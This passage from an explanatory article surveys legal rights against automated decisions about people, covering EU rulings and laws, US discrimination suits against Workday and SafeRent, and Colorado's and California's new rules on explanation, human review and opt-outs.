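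The Dutch data protection authority later found that no human had reviewed some of Uber's driver suspensions. Between 2018 and 2022, software blocked drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, cites the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in August 2026. Uber has appealed. It says its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

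### What an explanation must contain

The Austrian phone customer, whom the courts call CK, had good reason to distrust what Dun & Bradstreet told her. The company said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information she received showed very good credit. But the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

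An Austrian court appointed an expert to determine what information Dun & Bradstreet had to give a woman it had scored. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have produced the same value. The company would also have had to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the information.

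In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement, but a company must still explain a complex system. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

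The letting company could apply this to an applicant who scored 46:

| | Weak explanation | Strong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | "Information from you and from third parties" | Six months of bank transactions, the application form, and a court record from March 2024 |
| Reason | "You did not meet our criteria" | The score was 46, and the company refuses anyone below 50 |
| What would have changed the result | Nothing stated | Without the court record, the score would have been 58 |
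| Next step | "This decision is final" | The applicant can dispute the record and ask a named agent to reconsider |

Even an applicant who has never been to court now knows what to challenge. But a company can choose which change to mention. If it says only that another €400 a month of income would also have raised the score to 50, that may be true, but the applicant will probably never discover the incorrect record. The company should therefore list the data that counted most against the person, even if this makes the tool look bad.

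An applicant can't verify the explanation alone, but an auditor can take a random sample of refusal letters, change the detail given as the reason in each applicant's data, and run the cases again. If the scores don't change as the stated reasons imply, the company is giving people false reasons. The auditor needs access to the tool but not to its code, so this test adds relatively little to the cost of an audit.

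Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court of Justice ruled that a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. The Court of Justice also held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access when it would reveal a business secret. Review by an authority or court protects genuine secrets, but it can be slow. CK won her original case in October 2019, and the European ruling came more than five years later.

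### Proposals to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it, as PPC Land explains.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has moved away from this. Its first compromise dropped the change to Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a commentary by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that wants the whole package rejected. Its second compromise keeps a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a Council note of 17 April.

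That text would still help companies. Under its preamble, an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could also make it. A lender could then rely on the contract exception more easily, although the borrower would keep the right to contest a refusal and have a human intervene. No change to Article 22 seems to have become law by early December 2026, and the European Parliament would also have to agree to any change.

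### Contesting a platform's decision

Under the DSA, a social network that removes a post or closes an account must give the user specific reasons. These include the facts it relied on, the law or rule it applied, and whether it used automation to find the post or decide what to do with it. The user then has six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't decide the complaint using only software. Small companies are exempt from the complaints rules unless they run a very large platform.

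A user who disagrees with the outcome can go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified as independent and competent. The body normally has 90 days to decide. It may charge the user at most a nominal fee, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. The decision doesn't bind the platform, but users can also go to court at any stage.

According to the European Commission, users have contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaints systems since 2024, and platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or 30%. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

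These figures show that complaining is often worthwhile, but they aren't error rates, because users choose which decisions to contest. Some reversals are also default decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, may decide for the user because the platform didn't send it the disputed post.

An auditor can still use the reversals to decide what to examine more closely. If a platform restores 60% of the contested posts in one language and 20% in another, its software may be worse at the first language, or its complaints staff may be worse at the second.

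### New rights for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22 for people who find work through an app. It covers the self-employed as well as employees, and also applies to systems that only support a decision about a worker. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and what data and criteria those systems use. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state.

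When a platform restricts, suspends or closes a worker's account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must send a substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within another two weeks, or pay compensation if correction is no longer possible. Under these deadlines, an Uber driver who sued for years would have had an answer within weeks.

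These rights depend on national law, and most governments missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for putting the directive into effect. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report based on a survey by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status.

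A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted three countries, not including Lithuania. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't even published a draft. According to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026), the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had recently asked the federal government for a draft.

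If a country is late in writing a directive into national law, workers there generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. A German courier who loses an account can still use the GDPR, which applies everywhere in the EU, but would have to show that the decision was solely automated. The Commission can take late governments to court, and the court can fine them, but this will take time.

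Mistaken suspensions seem to be common. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared. The figures are self-reported, and such surveys may attract people with a grievance, so the true share could be lower.

### What US lawsuits bring to light

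An American job applicant has no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, but an applicant who sues can demand evidence from the defendant. This process, called discovery, can produce records that the defendant would not show an outside auditor. A plaintiff reaches discovery only if the judge agrees that the law could apply to the defendant.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its software had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Workday replied, much as SCHUFA had, that its customers make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but let the case continue on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and the employers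 had allegedly handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates.

The European court addressed this gap by asking how strongly the bank relied on the score, while the American court asked whether the employer had delegated its own function. Under either approach, a developer whose software rejects people automatically is more legally exposed than one whose software only sorts files.

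In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action that rejected applicants aged 40 and over could join. She later ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched on certain AI features, so that the plaintiffs' lawyers could find out who might be affected. Neither rejected applicants nor a researcher sending test applications could have compiled that list.

The case has since widened. In June 2026 Workday argued that California's civil rights law didn't apply to the claims. The judge called the argument "odd" and said it would expose the California-based company to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that the court then refused to dismiss the claims,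 which include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law.

None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminates, and the court still has to decide whether the age claims can continue as a single case. If Workday's AI never scored these applicants, it should be possible to confirm that from the logs.

A case against SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, shows how a lawsuit can change a system without establishing what was wrong with it. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with references from her landlord and a housing voucher that would have covered much of the rent. SafeRent gave her 324 points, and the building required 443. The management company told her it couldn't override the result and didn't accept appeals.

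She and other tenants argued that the score relied on credit history and ignored the value of the voucher, and so disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent denied this. In 2023 a federal judge let the housing discrimination claims against it proceed, even though landlords choose their own cut-off scores. Under a settlement approved in November 2024, SafeRent paid about $2.3 million and agreed that for five years it would not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an outside fair-housing body had validated it.

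The settlement helped future applicants across the country. But there was no trial, so the public still doesn't know how the score treated different groups. Courts also commonly let companies keep documents from discovery confidential, so a lawsuit can give the plaintiffs' experts excellent evidence while the public learns only what the parties announce.

### Who still enforces disparate-impact law

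The Mobley and SafeRent cases both rely on disparate impact, the claim that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Such claims suit disputes over algorithms because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

The federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make disparate impact a low priority. The EEOC, the federal job discrimination agency, gave staff until the end of September to close complaints based solely on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

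Applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because an executive order can't repeal a statute and Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, has expressly allowed such claims since 1991. But they have lost an investigator that could demand a company's records at no cost to them, so they need a lawyer willing to pay for the statistical analysis. That favours large cases over a complaint about one small employer.

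Some states have continued to act against discrimination by automated systems. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, after the state's attorney general alleged that it hadn't tested its lending models for disparate impact. Earnest must now test them. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in ways that result in illegal discrimination, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes.

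California's employment rules have covered automated hiring tools since October 2025. Employers must keep data from these tools for four years, and a company's testing for bias, or its failure to test, is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Employers therefore have a practical reason to commission a good audit, even though the rules don't require one.

### Colorado and California from January 2027

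Colorado passed the first broad US law on AI decisions in 2024. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers also had to write impact assessments and run a risk management programme. Companies complained about the burden, and Elon Musk's AI company, x.AI, sued. The state never enforced the law. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops all three duties and gives people rights against individual decisions.

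The new law covers decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, healthcare, education, essential government services, and the sale or lease of homes. It applies when software output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Goodwin thinks this threshold may be lower than the old one, so the new law may cover more decisions, though it requires less of companies.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) sets out the procedure. A company must announce that it uses such a system. If the result is bad for the person, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, the authority to overrule the result and access to the relevant evidence, and must not simply defer to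 the software. The reviewers whom the Amsterdam court called symbolic would probably not meet these requirements.

If the letting company operated in Denver, an applicant whose court record was wrong could have it corrected. An applicant whose record was accurate but misleading would have less to gain, because companies don't have to correct scores or predictions. They would depend on the human review, and the company might argue that reviewing 1,488 refusals a year isn't commercially reasonable. The law also excludes some uses of software to prevent fraud, so it might not protect drivers like those Uber accused of fraud.

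Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before facing action, if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. For claims under the state's existing discrimination laws, courts must divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and a contract can't shift that liability. Goodwin expects this to encourage both to test their systems anyway. When Colorado adopted the law, x.AI's lawsuit could still have delayed it, so companies should check its status before January.

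The California Privacy Protection Agency completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. From January 2027, companies must let people opt out before the system decides, unless they offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Employers can also refuse an opt-out from some hiring tools if the tool works for its purpose and doesn't illegally discriminate, which they can hardly know without testing it.

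| | GDPR | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Listed decisions that software materially influences | Significant decisions in which software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement |
| Before the decision | Notice that the company automates decisions, with meaningful information about the logic | Notice of use | Notice of use and, usually, a right to opt out |
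| Explanation | On request | Within 30 days of a bad result | On request |
| Human involvement | Intervention and a right to contest | Review, if commercially reasonable | An appeal, if the business offers one instead of the opt-out |
| Who enforces these rights | Data protection authorities, and individuals in court | The attorney general | The privacy agency and the attorney general |

An opt-out is hard to use well because applicants must choose before they know the result. Someone who suspects that the software marks down gaps in a CV can't tell whether a human recruiter would be more lenient. Colorado's rights begin after an unfavourable decision, when the flat or job may already have gone to someone else.

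### Rights for individuals or duties for the whole system

Colorado replaced system-wide duties with individual rights. A good argument for those rights is that an applicant who is wrongly matched to someone else's court record can recognize an error the company doesn't know about. She can act without waiting for a regulator to get involved, and she is owed an answer even if the tool is right about nearly everyone else.

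The weakness is that few people complain. In a survey cited by PPC Land, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. New York received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The letting company's tool would refuse 1,152 reliable tenants a year. If one in 20 contested the refusal and all of them won, about 58 would get a flat and 1,094 would not. The 58 would probably have more free time, better English and more experience of arguing with institutions than the rest.

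Individual rights also don't help with harms that people can't see. Facebook users couldn't contest housing advertisements they were never shown. Only someone who examines the whole system can find that kind of harm, which is the strongest reason to impose duties on the company whether or not anyone complains. Such duties can also stop a fault before anyone loses out on a home.

An impact assessment protects nobody if it is filed away and ignored, and few people outside the company ever read one. Colorado's old law would mostly have let companies keep their assessments to themselves unless the attorney general asked for them. Even a regulator who reads an assessment may not learn that an individual court record is wrong.

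The two approaches work better together, as the Uber case shows. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the investigation to complaints from 171 French drivers, whom a human rights organisation had brought together. The joint complaint led regulators to examine the whole system, whereas a complaint from one driver might have restored only that driver's account. The Dutch authority says Uber has stopped the practice, but the fine came six years after the complaint.

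A company can make this connection much faster itself. When the letting company corrects one applicant's court record, it should find which matching rule caused the error, search the log for everyone else refused under the same rule, and contact them. A law could require this search after every successful complaint. One person's objection would then help people who did not know they had grounds to object, and the next auditor could check whether the company had done the search.
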